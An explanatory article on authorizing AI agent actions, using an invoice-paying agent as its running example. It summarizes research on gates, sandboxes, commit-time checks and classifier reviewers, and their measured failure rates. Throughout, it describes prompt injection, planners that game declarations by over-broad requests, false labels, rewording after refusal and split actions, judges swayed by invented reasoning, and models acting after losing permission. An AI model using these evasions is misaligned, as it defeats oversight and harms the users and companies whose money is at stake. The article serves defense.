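With an invented account number, the canonical form might look like this:

```
{"account":"NL00BANK0000000217","cents":48000,"currency":"EUR",
 "invoice":"1042","operation":"pay_supplier","task":"1187"}
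```

Different steps catch different problems:

| What happens after the approval | Result |
|---|---|
| The planner sends the same fields in another order | The digest is the same, so the payment goes through |
| The amount changes to 4,800 euros | The digest differs, so the executor refuses |
| The same approval arrives twice | The executor has marked its number as used and refuses |
| The approval arrives on Saturday | It has expired |
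| A colleague pays the invoice by hand | The last look at the ledger stops the payment |

Most tool calls use JSON, a text format for structured data. *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)*, by Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, defines a canonical form, or single standard way to write the same JSON data, because two programs can compute the same digest only if they start from identical text. A general scheme like this doesn't treat 480 euros and 48,000 cents as equal, so the authorizer must convert the units itself.

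Rewriting too much is also risky. In the email example from Fatmi, the canonical form drops a space at the end of the message. That is harmless in an email, but in code a space can change what the program does. The executor should therefore send the canonical version and discard the planner's original.

The canonical form should also include a task number. Fatmi's authorizer recognizes duplicates by their digest, and in a test with a million copies of one request on a single computer, no action ran twice. But the digest in the email example covers only the tool, recipient, subject and text, so if a user wanted to send the same reminder again next month, it would look like a duplicate. Different task numbers would give the two requests different digests.

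### Payment codes in Europe

European law already requires this kind of binding for many online payments. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) requires payers to prove their identity in at least two ways, such as with a password and a phone. This produces a code that the bank may accept only once. The code must be specific to the amount and payee that the payer agreed to, and changing either invalidates it. The regulation calls this dynamic linking. The bank must also tell the payer both details and protect the displayed information from tampering.

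A code for 480 euros to Northwind would therefore fail for 4,800 euros or for another supplier. But the code doesn't have to cover the invoice number, and the bank doesn't have to check whether the company still owes the money.

The rule is looser for batches, where the code must match the total and the list of payees. Suppose a batch pays 480 euros to Northwind and 9,800 to another supplier. If hostile software swapped the two amounts, the total and the payees would stay the same, so the rule as worded might let the bank accept the original code. To prevent this, an authorizer's digest should cover every line of a batch.

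Under one exemption, a bank may skip the code for payees on the payer's list of trusted beneficiaries. If the company had listed all 300 suppliers, the bank could pay 9,800 euros to the wrong one without asking for a code. Another exemption covers dedicated corporate payment systems if regulators are satisfied that they are equally secure. A company that runs an invoice agent should check which exemptions its bank uses.

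The EU is reforming its payment law, including the rules on strong authentication, according to Agence Europe's *EU countries approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform* (2026). Berryman (2026), in *Two EU sites, two clocks*, reports that the Council adopted its position on 29 October by 27 votes to 0. Parliament had not yet held its second reading, so the reform was not law in early November.

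### What Bybit's signers approved

A digest binds an approval to data, but people approve what they see on a screen. On 21 February 2025, thieves took about $1.46 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, then the largest theft of its kind. Bybit kept the money in a contract account that required at least three people to sign each transaction. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) reports that the signers reviewed what looked like a routine internal transfer. The transaction they signed gave the attackers control of the account.

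Bybit managed the account through a website run by the wallet maker Safe, and the attackers had altered that website. Investigators traced the change to a Safe developer's compromised computer, according to The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025). The altered site targeted only Bybit's wallets and showed signers the destination they expected, as the Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* explains. The FBI attributed the theft to a North Korean group.

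The signatures were genuine, and the contract carried out the transaction they covered. Comparing digests at that point would have revealed nothing wrong, because the mismatch was between the transaction and what the screen showed. The signers also had separate hardware devices that could have shown them the difference, but Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* reports that they approved without verifying the full details there. Rivas and colleagues point out that the important part would have appeared as unreadable code, so a careful signer might have missed it too.

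Safe later added a check that each signature matches the transaction submitted with it. This helps but isn't enough, because attackers who control a website can still change what it displays. Rivas and colleagues suggest that an independent service with its own policies might have stopped the theft. For example, an authorizer that allowed this account to make only plain transfers to Bybit's other wallets would have refused the transaction regardless of what the screen showed. In the invoice case, the clerk's approval screen should display the same data that the digest covers.

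### Measuring each safeguard

In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (September 2026), Jing tested how much each part of such a system contributes. The agent runs commands and changes files on a computer. A policy gate serves as the authorizer, a separate executor runs the actions, and an auditor reviews the log. The planner can submit either an ordinary text command or a structured declaration with an operation from a fixed list, full file paths and typed arguments.

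Jing wrote 313 test cases and ran them on eight versions of the system:

- 54 legitimate tasks
- 74 openly dangerous actions
- 122 forbidden actions in disguise
- 31 attempts to misuse an approval
- 32 cases with a broken component, such as a missing policy file

Five of the disguised actions could not have run on any version, which left 117 for the main comparison:

| Version | Disguised attacks that succeeded |
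|---|---|
| No gate | 115 of 117 (98.3%) |
| Gate that checks text commands | 51 of 117 (43.6%) |
| Full design without a sandbox | 36 of 117 (30.8%) |
| Full design with a sandbox, as deployed | 9 of 117 (7.7%) |

The sandbox is an operating-system feature that limits which files a program can change, even when the gate has approved the action. It stopped 27 of the 36 attacks that got past everything else. Without it, nearly a third of the disguised attacks would have succeeded, so the 7.7% reflects the sandbox as well as the gate.

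The version that accepted only structured declarations let through four of the 18 attacks available in structured form, or 22.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of 9% to 45%. The full design without a sandbox let through 30.8%, which falls within that interval, so the test can't show whether structured declarations are safer.

The deployed version also refused 6 of the 54 legitimate tasks (11.1%). The gate had approved all six, but the sandbox blocked them because its list of permitted folders was narrower than the gate's. Matching the two lists should remove most of these false refusals.

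The figures for the deployed version come from a model of how the sandbox behaves. Jing also ran 94 of the attacks against the real sandbox. Of the 66 that properly tested it, five (7.6%) had an effect. The closeness to the model's 7.7% offers limited reassurance, because the model also predicted five successes among the 94 attacks, and all five predictions were wrong. One real attack deleted a file outside the permitted area, which the model treated as impossible. The sandbox still clearly helps. When 88 attacks were run with it on and off, 45 more succeeded with it off.

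Jing is the study's only author and ran everything on one Windows computer, so the percentages may differ elsewhere.

### Why checking the declaration was not enough

The first version of Jing's system computed a digest of the declaration alone. A declaration can name a file to run without including the file's contents, so the planner could get approval for a harmless file and then change it without changing the digest. Jing ran seven attacks of this kind, and two of them deleted a decoy file.

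Jing then made the approval cover the file's exact contents and added a further check just before execution, and none of the seven attacks ran. Across all 31 attempts to misuse an approval, adding the executor's check of the file raised the share blocked from 61.3% to 90.3%. The invoice agent would have the same weakness if it paid suppliers by uploading a file to the bank. An approval for "upload Friday's payments" must cover every payee and amount in that file.

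A later version still blocked only 77.8% of attempts to reuse an approval. After Jing made approvals single-use, it blocked every attempt. This protection needs a reliable record of which approvals the executor has used. When eight programs wrote to Jing's log at once, the log lost 31% of the entries, and a lost entry could make a used approval look new. Making the programs take turns stopped the losses.

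Jing found all of these defects by running tests rather than by reviewing the design. Another bug made the gate refuse all declarations of two kinds, which looked like stricter security until Jing noticed that the corresponding functions no longer worked.

### Models that police themselves

Jing also tested whether a prompt could replace the gate. Jing instructed Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra to require explicit approval before any dangerous action, then had each model judge 150 of the cases five times. Together they permitted 78.1% of the openly dangerous actions and 94.7% of the disguised ones.

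These figures understate how well the models would do with a human reviewer. Jing counted requests for confirmation as permission, assuming that the agent would answer them itself. GPT-6 Astra never refused outright, but it asked for confirmation in about a third of all calls, and a human reviewer could have denied those.

The models also gave inconsistent answers, even at the setting meant to minimise randomness. Depending on the model, all five answers to the same case agreed only 49% to 71% of the time. A deterministic gate such as Jing's always gives the same answer to the same input.

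### Checking authority at the last moment

An approval can match the payment exactly and still be out of date. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, July 2026) examined 17 security flaws that the makers of three AI agent products had fixed. In 12, the product did something the approval had never covered, such as running a command with arguments hidden from the user. In the other five, something changed after the approval, such as the contents of an approved script. Thirteen of the flaws were in one product, OpenClaw, so the sample is weak evidence of how common the problem is.

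Santos-Grueiro proposes commit-time authorization, which requires five facts to be true when an effect becomes permanent:

| Fact | For invoice 1042 |
|---|---|
| The approval is still in force | Nobody has withdrawn approval for the 480 euros |
| The facts behind it are current | The invoice is open and has not changed |
| Required earlier steps are complete | Any second review has finished |
| The action matches the approval | The bank call has the approved payee and amount |
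| The task may still proceed | Nobody has cancelled task 1187 |

All five must belong to the same approval. Suppose the company approves version 1 of Northwind's invoice, and Northwind then sends a corrected version 2. The company approves that as well but later withdraws the second approval and forgets about the first:

| Approval | Still in force? | For the current invoice? |
|---|---|---|
| A, for version 1 | Yes | No |
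| B, for version 2 | No | Yes |

A careless authorizer could find one approval in force and one for the current invoice, and pay. Yet no approval in force covers version 2. With *J* for an approval and *f* for a required fact, the two rules differ only in their order:

- Careless rule: for every *f*, there is some *J* that supplies it.
- Commit-time authorization: there is some *J* that supplies every *f*.

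If the company later approves version 2 again, the new approval is sufficient and the two older ones don't matter.

The check and the effect must also happen as one indivisible step. Otherwise, the clerk could cancel after the check but before the payment. A single database could ensure this by locking the relevant records, but here the company keeps the approvals and the bank keeps the money. Santos-Grueiro's solution is a reservation, a single-use permission that covers one exact payment and expires after a time τ. The bank uses up the reservation in the same step as it makes the payment.

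If each side's clock is accurate to within ε, the payment can happen at most τ + 2ε after the company issues the reservation. With a one-minute reservation and clocks accurate to one second, that is 62 seconds during which the clerk's cancellation could fail to stop the payment. A shorter reservation reduces this risk but causes more false refusals. In tests on cloud computers with 16 simultaneous requests for separate records, about 96% finished within 100 milliseconds and nearly all within 300, so a minute may be much longer than necessary.

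### What the proofs and tests found

Santos-Grueiro used Lean to prove that every effect in a model of the system has a complete, valid approval when it happens. The proof assumes that every action goes through the check, that the check and the effect happen in one step, and that the policy lists every relevant fact. The rule about invoice versions also requires accurate records and a unique identifier for each approval. The proof covers the model, not the Python programs used in the tests.

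Those tests included tasks in which someone withdrew an approval or changed a fact behind it while the agent was working. The prompt told each model to act only while its authority remained valid. Without a final check, the models made these numbers of unauthorized changes in 36 runs:

| Model | No notice of the change | With a notice |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 |
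| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 |

Claude Fable 5 showed a similar pattern, but its provider blocked many of the runs. Stronger models nearly always complied with a notice that arrived in time. A notice doesn't help if the change comes after the model's last turn. In a test with LangChain, a popular toolkit for building agents, the change came after the model had requested an action but before the toolkit ran it. All 28 affected actions ran without valid authority, but the system refused them all when the final check was in place.

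Ordinary performance scores can miss such errors. In three customer-service tasks from the τ-bench benchmark, all five models made changes after losing permission, though Qwen did so in only one of its three runs. The benchmark's scorer gave every run with such a change full marks because it compares only the final database with the expected one.

The added software took less than a millisecond on average in a process of about 50 milliseconds. Services that made the same checks themselves were equally safe, so a company can apply the rule without this particular program. But the choice of facts to check matters. In the LangChain tests, the policy tied each approval to a whole record, so a change to an unrelated field caused several false refusals. If the invoice approval covered Northwind's entire supplier record, a new telephone number would block the payment.

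### Checking where each value came from

A current approval is little protection if planted text supplied its contents. In another July paper, Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, proposes a system called CXI that also checks who or what was allowed to choose each value. For invoice 1042, it would work like this:

1. CXI writes the payment in canonical form and adds the versions of the policy and data it relies on. This record is called the manifest.
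2. It checks the source of each field. The account must come from the supplier register and the amount from the clerk's message. The invoice may supply a payment reference, but only after trusted code has validated it, and only for that field.
3. It works out what the bank call will do and compares this with the authorized effect.
4. It checks that the agent has permission to make a payment now. A retry or a second payment also needs permission.
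5. It uses up that permission and issues a short-lived right to execute the manifest.
6. The executor makes the payment.

The 9,800-euro payment requested in the white text fails at step 2 because the invoice is not an authorized source for the payee. A second 480-euro payment to Northwind has the right value in every field, but it fails at step 4 because the clerk asked for only one payment.

Step 3 matters more for actions such as changing a program, because the same edit can have a different result if someone has changed the program since the approval. CXI therefore authorizes the exact files that the edit will produce and refuses the edit if the starting version is different.

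Santos-Grueiro first compared CXI with a format-only check on 192 constructed cases. A format check can confirm that a field contains an account number but can't verify who chose the number. It let an unauthorized action run in every case, while CXI let none run.

In 400 live coding tasks, Santos-Grueiro observed no unauthorized field, effect or action getting through. CXI was less impressive as a way to get work done:

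| Outcome | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Completed safely | 231 |
| The system could not read the model's output | 73 |
| No authorization for the proposed effect | 61 |
| Authorized and carried out, but the task failed | 35 |

In another 720 runs on AgentDojo, across six test conditions, the agents completed 199 tasks safely, and again no unauthorized action got through CXI.

CXI depends on good policies, which take careful work to write. The policies for 24 tools covered 149 fields, 85 of which needed protection. An initial review found 18 problems, nine of them serious. For example, some policies treated a written claim of approval as real approval, and others classified content that could change a program's behaviour as ordinary text. CXI also rejects any field that its policy doesn't classify. If the bank added an optional field for urgent transfers, CXI would refuse payments that used it until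 someone decided who may set it.

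## Should the authorizer read the planner's explanation?

A deterministic gate doesn't need the planner's reasons, because it only compares a payment with rules and records. When those don't settle a case, a person or a second language model may have to decide. For example, if the clerk asks for a payment of 480 euros and the planner proposes 470.40, the amount will look wrong to the reviewer unless the planner mentions the early-payment discount.

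The planner can explain a bad payment as fluently as a good one. If the white text misleads it into paying 9,800 euros to another supplier, it may also claim that the clerk approved the overdue balance last week. A reviewer who believes this will approve a payment they would otherwise have good reason to refuse.

### How explanations change a verdict

*Gaming the Judge* (2026) measured this effect on language models that judge whether an agent has completed a task on the web. The researchers rewrote the agents' written reasoning in 800 records of their work but left the actions and screenshots unchanged, so any change in the verdict came from the new wording. In one example, an agent that needed a booking from 30 March clicked on 31 March. The judge noticed the mistake in the original record, but not after the researchers added a claim that the agent had selected the right date.

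Invented claims of progress made two of the nine judges, GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V, accept 20 to 30 percentage points more failed tasks. A more confident tone, with no new claims, added 5 to 10 points. Warning the judges not to trust the agent's reasoning helped only partly. For GPT-4o, it cut the increase from 27 points to 18.

The same study also contains evidence for letting a reviewer read explanations. Without the agents' original, unaltered reasoning, many judges recognised fewer of the tasks that agents had completed, by up to about 13 points. The judges were 2024 and 2025 models assessing finished tasks, so the figures may not carry over to an authorizer deciding on one payment.

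People take similar shortcuts. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) reviews research in which users took fluent writing as a sign of accuracy and experienced developers treated a coding agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do.

### Claude Code's auto mode

The AI company Anthropic keeps the planner's prose away from the authorizer in Claude Code, its coding agent. In auto mode, a language model replaces the person who would otherwise approve risky actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three levels of checking:

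- Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead at once, as do most actions that the user's own rules allow.
- Edits to files inside the project also go ahead, because the user can review them later in the project's change history.
- A classifier, which is a separate language model, reviews everything else, such as shell commands and web requests.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the exact tool calls. Software removes the agent's own messages, so the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision. It also removes tool results, so text planted in a file or web page can't reach the classifier. If planted text leads the agent to try to send passwords to an unknown website, the classifier can still block the call, because the user never asked for that.

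The classifier works in two stages. A quick first pass flags anything doubtful, and a slower second pass reconsiders the flagged actions and releases those that seem harmless. Anthropic tested it on three sets of actions:

| Test set | Error measured | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls from employees' sessions | Harmless action refused | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went further than the user wanted | Dangerous action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
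| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Dangerous action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removed most false refusals but also released some dangerous actions. The 17% is the most important figure for safety because it comes from real sessions, but it represents only about nine actions, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

Anthropic also tested the classifier with more and less input. Adding the agent's messages and tool results made it perform worse on the 52 real actions. With only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but refused actions users had plainly asked for. Anthropic gives no figures for these comparisons. It added the messages and tool results together, so the test doesn't show how much the explanations alone hurt performance.

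Hiding the tool results prevents the classifier from checking where the agent got its values. If a user asks the agent to cancel a job and the agent proposes to cancel job abc123, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up that ID or invented it. In the invoice case, it couldn't tell whether an account number came from the supplier register or from the white text. An authorizer that checks the register itself, as in Santos-Grueiro's CXI, avoids this problem without relying on the planner's explanation.

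Anthropic has since restored some context in a similar way. According to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the classifier now receives extra facts about the project, such as whether code is going to a public destination and whether a command could discard unsaved work. After changes mainly of this kind, the classifier missed 7% of synthetic attacks in tests with the safety company Apollo Research, down from 12%.

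### Errors about consent

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. One example is the request "Clean up the PR", where a PR is a set of proposed code changes. If the agent responds with a force-push, it overwrites the code's shared history. The request is related to the force-push but doesn't mention it. The classifier treats the request as approval without checking whether it covers so much damage.

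The invoice agent's authorizer could make the same mistake. If the clerk writes "Sort out the Northwind account", a payment of 4,800 euros might seem authorized because it goes to Northwind. The planner's explanation would probably make this mistake more likely, since it would present the payment as what the clerk wanted, which only the clerk can confirm.

An independent test suggests that vague requests are a serious weakness. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 requests written with a clear aim but unclear limits. Auto mode allowed 81.0% of the actions it should have stopped. One reason is that 36.8% of all actions that changed something were edits to project files, which the classifier never reviews. Among the 160 actions it did review, the classifier missed 70.3% of those it should have refused and refused 31.9% of the legitimate ones.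 Because the requests were deliberately ambiguous, Ji and colleagues don't see these results as contradicting Anthropic's.

The verdict also depends heavily on the user's own messages. In *Ajar* (2026), auto mode allowed every call in the test when the instruction to make it appeared in the user's message. That is reasonable if the user wrote the message, but the system must then keep text from any other source out of the user's messages.

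### A reviewer that reads more

OpenAI chose a different design for its coding agent, Codex. *Auto-review* describes a reviewer that reads the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and the relevant tool calls and results, but not the agent's private reasoning. This reviewer can see where a job number came from, but it may also read text planted in a tool result.

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that the reviewer approved 99.1% of real requests from OpenAI's own use. It refused 90.3% of synthetic actions that went too far and 99.3% of synthetic attacks through planted text. They also found cases where testers misled it into approving commands.

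These test sets differ too much from Anthropic's for a direct comparison. In a test that Anthropic commissioned, Trajectory Labs ran both products ten times on each of 72 scenarios with planted instructions. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. Even without auto mode, attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so most of the difference probably comes from the planners rather than the reviewers. With neither Auto-review nor its sandbox, attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time, so a reviewer that reads the agent's updates can still be useful.

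### How carefully people review

A human reviewer may know what the user wants, but agents often ask for approval so many times that people stop reading the requests, a problem researchers call approval fatigue. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) found that 15 of 21 agent systems in real-world use ask for approval during a task, and that a single coding task can trigger dozens of prompts. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents.

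Part of the problem is that a prompt may not show what the user is approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt for `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code is in that file. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and pressure to deliver, so a system shouldn't treat them as evidence of what the user prefers.

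In August 2026, Anthropic published a comparison of human reviewers with auto mode. It hired 1,053 paid professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They knew that they were under evaluation but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command, which never actually ran. Auto mode judged the same commands:

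| | Auto mode refused | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the commands, and auto mode caught 89%. Testers refused about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue during the session explains only a small part of the failure, since testers missed most of the commands from the start.

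Anthropic was testing its own product, and the study's design probably favoured the classifier. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less reason to be careful. The commands were clearly dangerous, whereas auto mode did much worse on the ambiguous cases from Ji and colleagues. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier refused in this study.

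Anthropic's data from real use show a similar pattern. Among sessions flagged by Anthropic's safety system, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. These data are also hard to interpret, because people who choose different modes may give their agents different work.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a study in which people did much better than Anthropic's testers. The 113 participants, none of them software professionals, supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. Participants who reviewed every action from a plain-language description blocked 59.6% of the unrequested actions and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones. The session was short and unwanted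 actions were common, so participants had more reason to stay alert than Anthropic's testers did.

Showing fewer prompts wasn't enough to improve decisions. Another group in Yan's study first set their own rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They received an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but they approved 66.8% of the unwanted actions that reached them, compared with 40.3% in the group that reviewed everything. They had mostly chosen "ask" as their rule, which postponed the decision.

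### Descriptions that the planner doesn't write

A program can generate a description of an action from the call itself. If the planner writes "480 euros to Northwind" but the call sends 9,800 euros to another supplier, the generated description will show the 9,800-euro payment.

Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, tested such descriptions on 15 language models that acted as reviewers. The models refused 30% of the attacks when they saw only the agent's description, and 98% with the generated description. The generated description also raised their refusals of harmless requests that resembled attacks from 0 to 16%. In most of these false refusals, the models objected to placeholder text that the researchers had used instead of real message contents. Without those objections, the false refusal rate would have been about 2%.

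Adding the agent's explanation to the generated description, in a box marked as untrusted, made no measurable difference to these models. The study included no people, who might respond differently. When Kodathala and colleagues simulated a reviewer who always believes the agent's text, attacks succeeded 54% of the time with the box and 5% without it. Leaving out the explanation is therefore safer if the reviewer may be careless.

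An accurate description of one action can still omit something important from earlier steps. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give an example in which a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an auditor only the totals. Planted text leads the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look acceptable. Eighty volunteers reviewed requests like this one, using one of four displays:

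| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Call details, user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with a statement of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

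In the invoice example, the last display stated that the attachment came from raw invoice rows. This design takes such statements from trusted records of the agent's actions, never from the agent's own account. Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. The benefit of the final statement is uncertain, because the 95% interval for its effect runs from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. A clearer display can also create false confidence. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people found errors faster with a new interface and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate.

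For a shell command, even the exact text may not reveal the effect. The command `make clean` might delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another. A system called Caper, from Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, therefore runs each command in a sandbox with no network access. It gives a language model a report of what changed and undoes the changes if the model refuses. Wu and colleagues tested it on tasks with hidden harm and on otherwise identical tasks without it:

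| What the reviewing model read | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless tasks with a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Command | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| Whole conversation | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Command and observed effects | 1.0% | 0% |
| Whole conversation and observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Letting the model read the conversation reduced harm but increased false refusals. Showing it the call's effects reduced both, and adding the conversation then brought no further benefit. A company can't try out a real bank payment and then undo it, but the main effect of a payment is usually clear from the call itself.

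### Using an explanation safely

The planner's explanation can still tell the authorizer where to look. For the invoice, the authorizer could treat different explanations like this:

| Planner's explanation | What the authorizer can do |
|---|---|
| "Northwind offers 2% off for early payment" | Look up the agreed terms and calculate 480 × 0.98 = 470.40 |
| "Northwind has changed banks" | Look for a confirmed change in the supplier register |
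| "The clerk agreed by phone" | Ask the clerk |
| "This payment is urgent" | Ignore it |

In the first two cases, the approval depends on the company's records. If they don't support the explanation, the authorizer should refuse the payment or ask a person.

Asking the clerk is the best remedy for errors about consent. Wang and colleagues cite research in which agents that could ask for clarification improved their success on underspecified tasks by up to 74%. The authorizer should write the question from the proposed call, such as "Pay Northwind 470.40 euros instead of 480?", because the planner's wording could mislead the clerk. It should then store the answer as a new instruction.

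Questions also have to be rare enough for people to read them. In an illustrative example from Trębacz and colleagues, Codex takes 10,000 actions, of which 720 need review. Auto-review refuses seven, and the agent finds a safer alternative for four of those. Only the other three lead to a question for the user.

Explanations are also useful after the event, and the reasoning fields in Sato's Intent Declaration Primitive are mainly for that. While the agent works, a separate monitor can read its reasoning and look for bad intentions that its actions don't reveal. Anthropic recommends this in addition to checking actions, as do Trębacz and colleagues. The monitor should be able to stop an action, for example if the planner writes that the invoice contained a note with instructions to pay a different supplier. But it shouldn't be able to approve an action that the authorizer has refused, however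 reassuring the planner's explanation is.

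## How can a planner game a declaration, and what limits it?

A planner games a declaration when it gets approval in a way that defeats the purpose of the check. Even if the authorizer ignores the planner's explanations, the planner still chooses what to propose. It can ask for more authority than a task needs, describe a serious action as a minor one, or divide a large action into small ones.

Many misleading declarations have other causes. Suppose the planner declares a payment of 4,800 euros for invoice 1042 instead of 480:

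| Cause | What happened | What helps after the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Error | The planner misplaced a decimal point | Tell the planner which field is wrong |
| Prompt injection | Text in the invoice supplied the larger amount | Stop the document from deciding the amount |
| Deliberate gaming | The planner expected the wrong amount to pass | Reveal little about the rule, and examine how the developer trained the planner |

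An authorizer that compares the amount with the clerk's message refuses the payment in all three cases. The cause matters when the authorizer explains the refusal, because a detailed error message that helps a confused planner correct itself also helps a gaming planner, or an attacker directing it, find a version that passes. A practical test for deliberate gaming is whether the planner's declarations change with its beliefs about what the authorizer will approve. This test doesn't require a theory of what the model wants.

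### Five ways to pass a check

A planner can ask for broader permission than it needs without saying anything false. To pay one 480-euro invoice, it could request permission to pay any listed supplier up to 10,000 euros in case the total changes. The best defence is to take the limits from the clerk's message, as Zhu and Wang do, so that a broad request can't widen them. Their gateway also hides tools that the task doesn't need, so a planner summarising records isn't shown the export tool. If the clerk's message leaves the amount open, the authorizer should judge a range by its most harmful value and treat "up to 10,000 euros" as a payment of 10,000.

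A false purpose can make broad access look reasonable. A planner could claim that it needs every supplier's bank details to look for changed accounts. The authorizer should ignore this claim and release only the records that the clerk's task requires. For invoice 1042, that is Northwind's account. Some tasks, such as a yearly review of all suppliers, do require the whole register. For those tasks, the authorizer can restrict what the planner does next, for example by blocking outgoing mail.

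A planner can label an effect as something milder, as with the disguised deletions in Zhu and Wang's trials, but this works only if the authorizer relies on the label. The authorizer can defend against it by computing the effect from the call. Sato considers a planner that repeatedly declares actions closely related to the ones it carries out, so that a serious mismatch goes unnoticed among many small ones. Sato's draft therefore requires an exact action name, rejects wildcards and calls for an alert when near-matches become frequent.

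A planner can also adjust its wording after a refusal. This is most useful against an authorizer that contains a language model, because a new wording may get a new verdict. Suppose such an authorizer refuses a bad declaration 90% of the time, and each new wording is an independent attempt. The chance that at least one attempt passes is 1 − 0.9<sup>*n*</sup> after *n* attempts:

| Attempts | Chance that one passes |
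|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 3 | 27% |
| 20 | 88% |

Real attempts wouldn't be fully independent, but a limit on retries clearly matters. Sato requires a planner that tries again to state what failed, what has changed and why the new approach should work. This is weak protection because the planner writes the answer itself and a vague one triggers only a warning. Sato's other rule, which sends the case to a person after too many refusals, is stronger. The authorizer should count refusals by task and effect, because if it counted them by wording, the planner could reset the count by rewording its declaration.

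Retries can also wear down human reviewers. Zhu and Wang consider an attacker who produces many plausible drafts to do this. They recommend limiting the number of drafts and counting each one as authority the system has granted, even before it runs.

A planner can get around limits on single actions by splitting one effect across several actions. If it splits a payment to stay below the company's ceiling, a running total for the task or the bank account stops it. Different kinds of action, such as reading the supplier register and sending an email, are harder to add up because they have no common unit, so the authorizer needs a list of forbidden combinations.

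### Forbidden combinations and shrinking budgets

Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, builds such a list into an authorizer. A program outside the model records the types of action that the agent has taken in a session and compares each new proposal with this history. For the invoice agent, the list could forbid reading bank details and sending external mail in the same session:

| Proposed action | Earlier actions in the session | Decision |
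|---|---|---|
| Read the supplier register | None | Allow |
| Tell the clerk that the payment is ready | Read bank details | Allow |
| Email an outside address | Read bank details, sent internal mail | Refuse |

The authorizer doesn't need the email's contents or the planner's reason for sending it, so it would also refuse a harmless message to Northwind. The list can include ordered sequences of three or more actions to cover leaks that pass through an intermediate file.

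Muruaga also gives each session budgets, such as a maximum number of irreversible actions. When one agent hands work to another, the second inherits what the first has already spent. If the limit is three irreversible actions and the first agent has used two, the second can take at most one. Its permissions also shrink. Let *R* be the permitted resources, *A* the permitted types of action, *D* the permitted classes of data and *X* the forbidden combinations. Combining the first agent's scope with the second agent's own role gives:

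(*R*<sub>1</sub> ∩ *R*<sub>2</sub>, *A*<sub>1</sub> ∩ *A*<sub>2</sub>, *D*<sub>1</sub> ∩ *D*<sub>2</sub>, *X*<sub>1</sub> ∪ *X*<sub>2</sub>)

The second agent keeps only the permissions that appear in both scopes, but every prohibition from either one applies to it.

Muruaga proves that no sequence of approved actions can produce a forbidden outcome, under three assumptions:

- Every forbidden outcome requires at least one pair of action types on the list.
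- The authorizer decides on one action at a time.
- The list stays the same throughout the session.

To produce the outcome, the agent would have to complete a listed pair. When it proposed the second action, the first would already be in the history, so the authorizer would refuse it.

In the tests, Muruaga inserted the attacker's tool call directly into the agent's work. The results therefore measure the authorizer and don't depend on whether the model would have fallen for the attack. The tests used AgentDojo and InjecAgent, another benchmark of attacks through planted text:

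| Attack | Succeeded without the authorizer | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Data theft, AgentDojo | 75% to 100%, depending on the setting | 0% |
| Destruction, AgentDojo | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| Manipulation, AgentDojo | 90.5% | 12.1% |
| Data theft, InjecAgent | 100% | 0% |
| Direct harm, InjecAgent | 100% | 60.4% |

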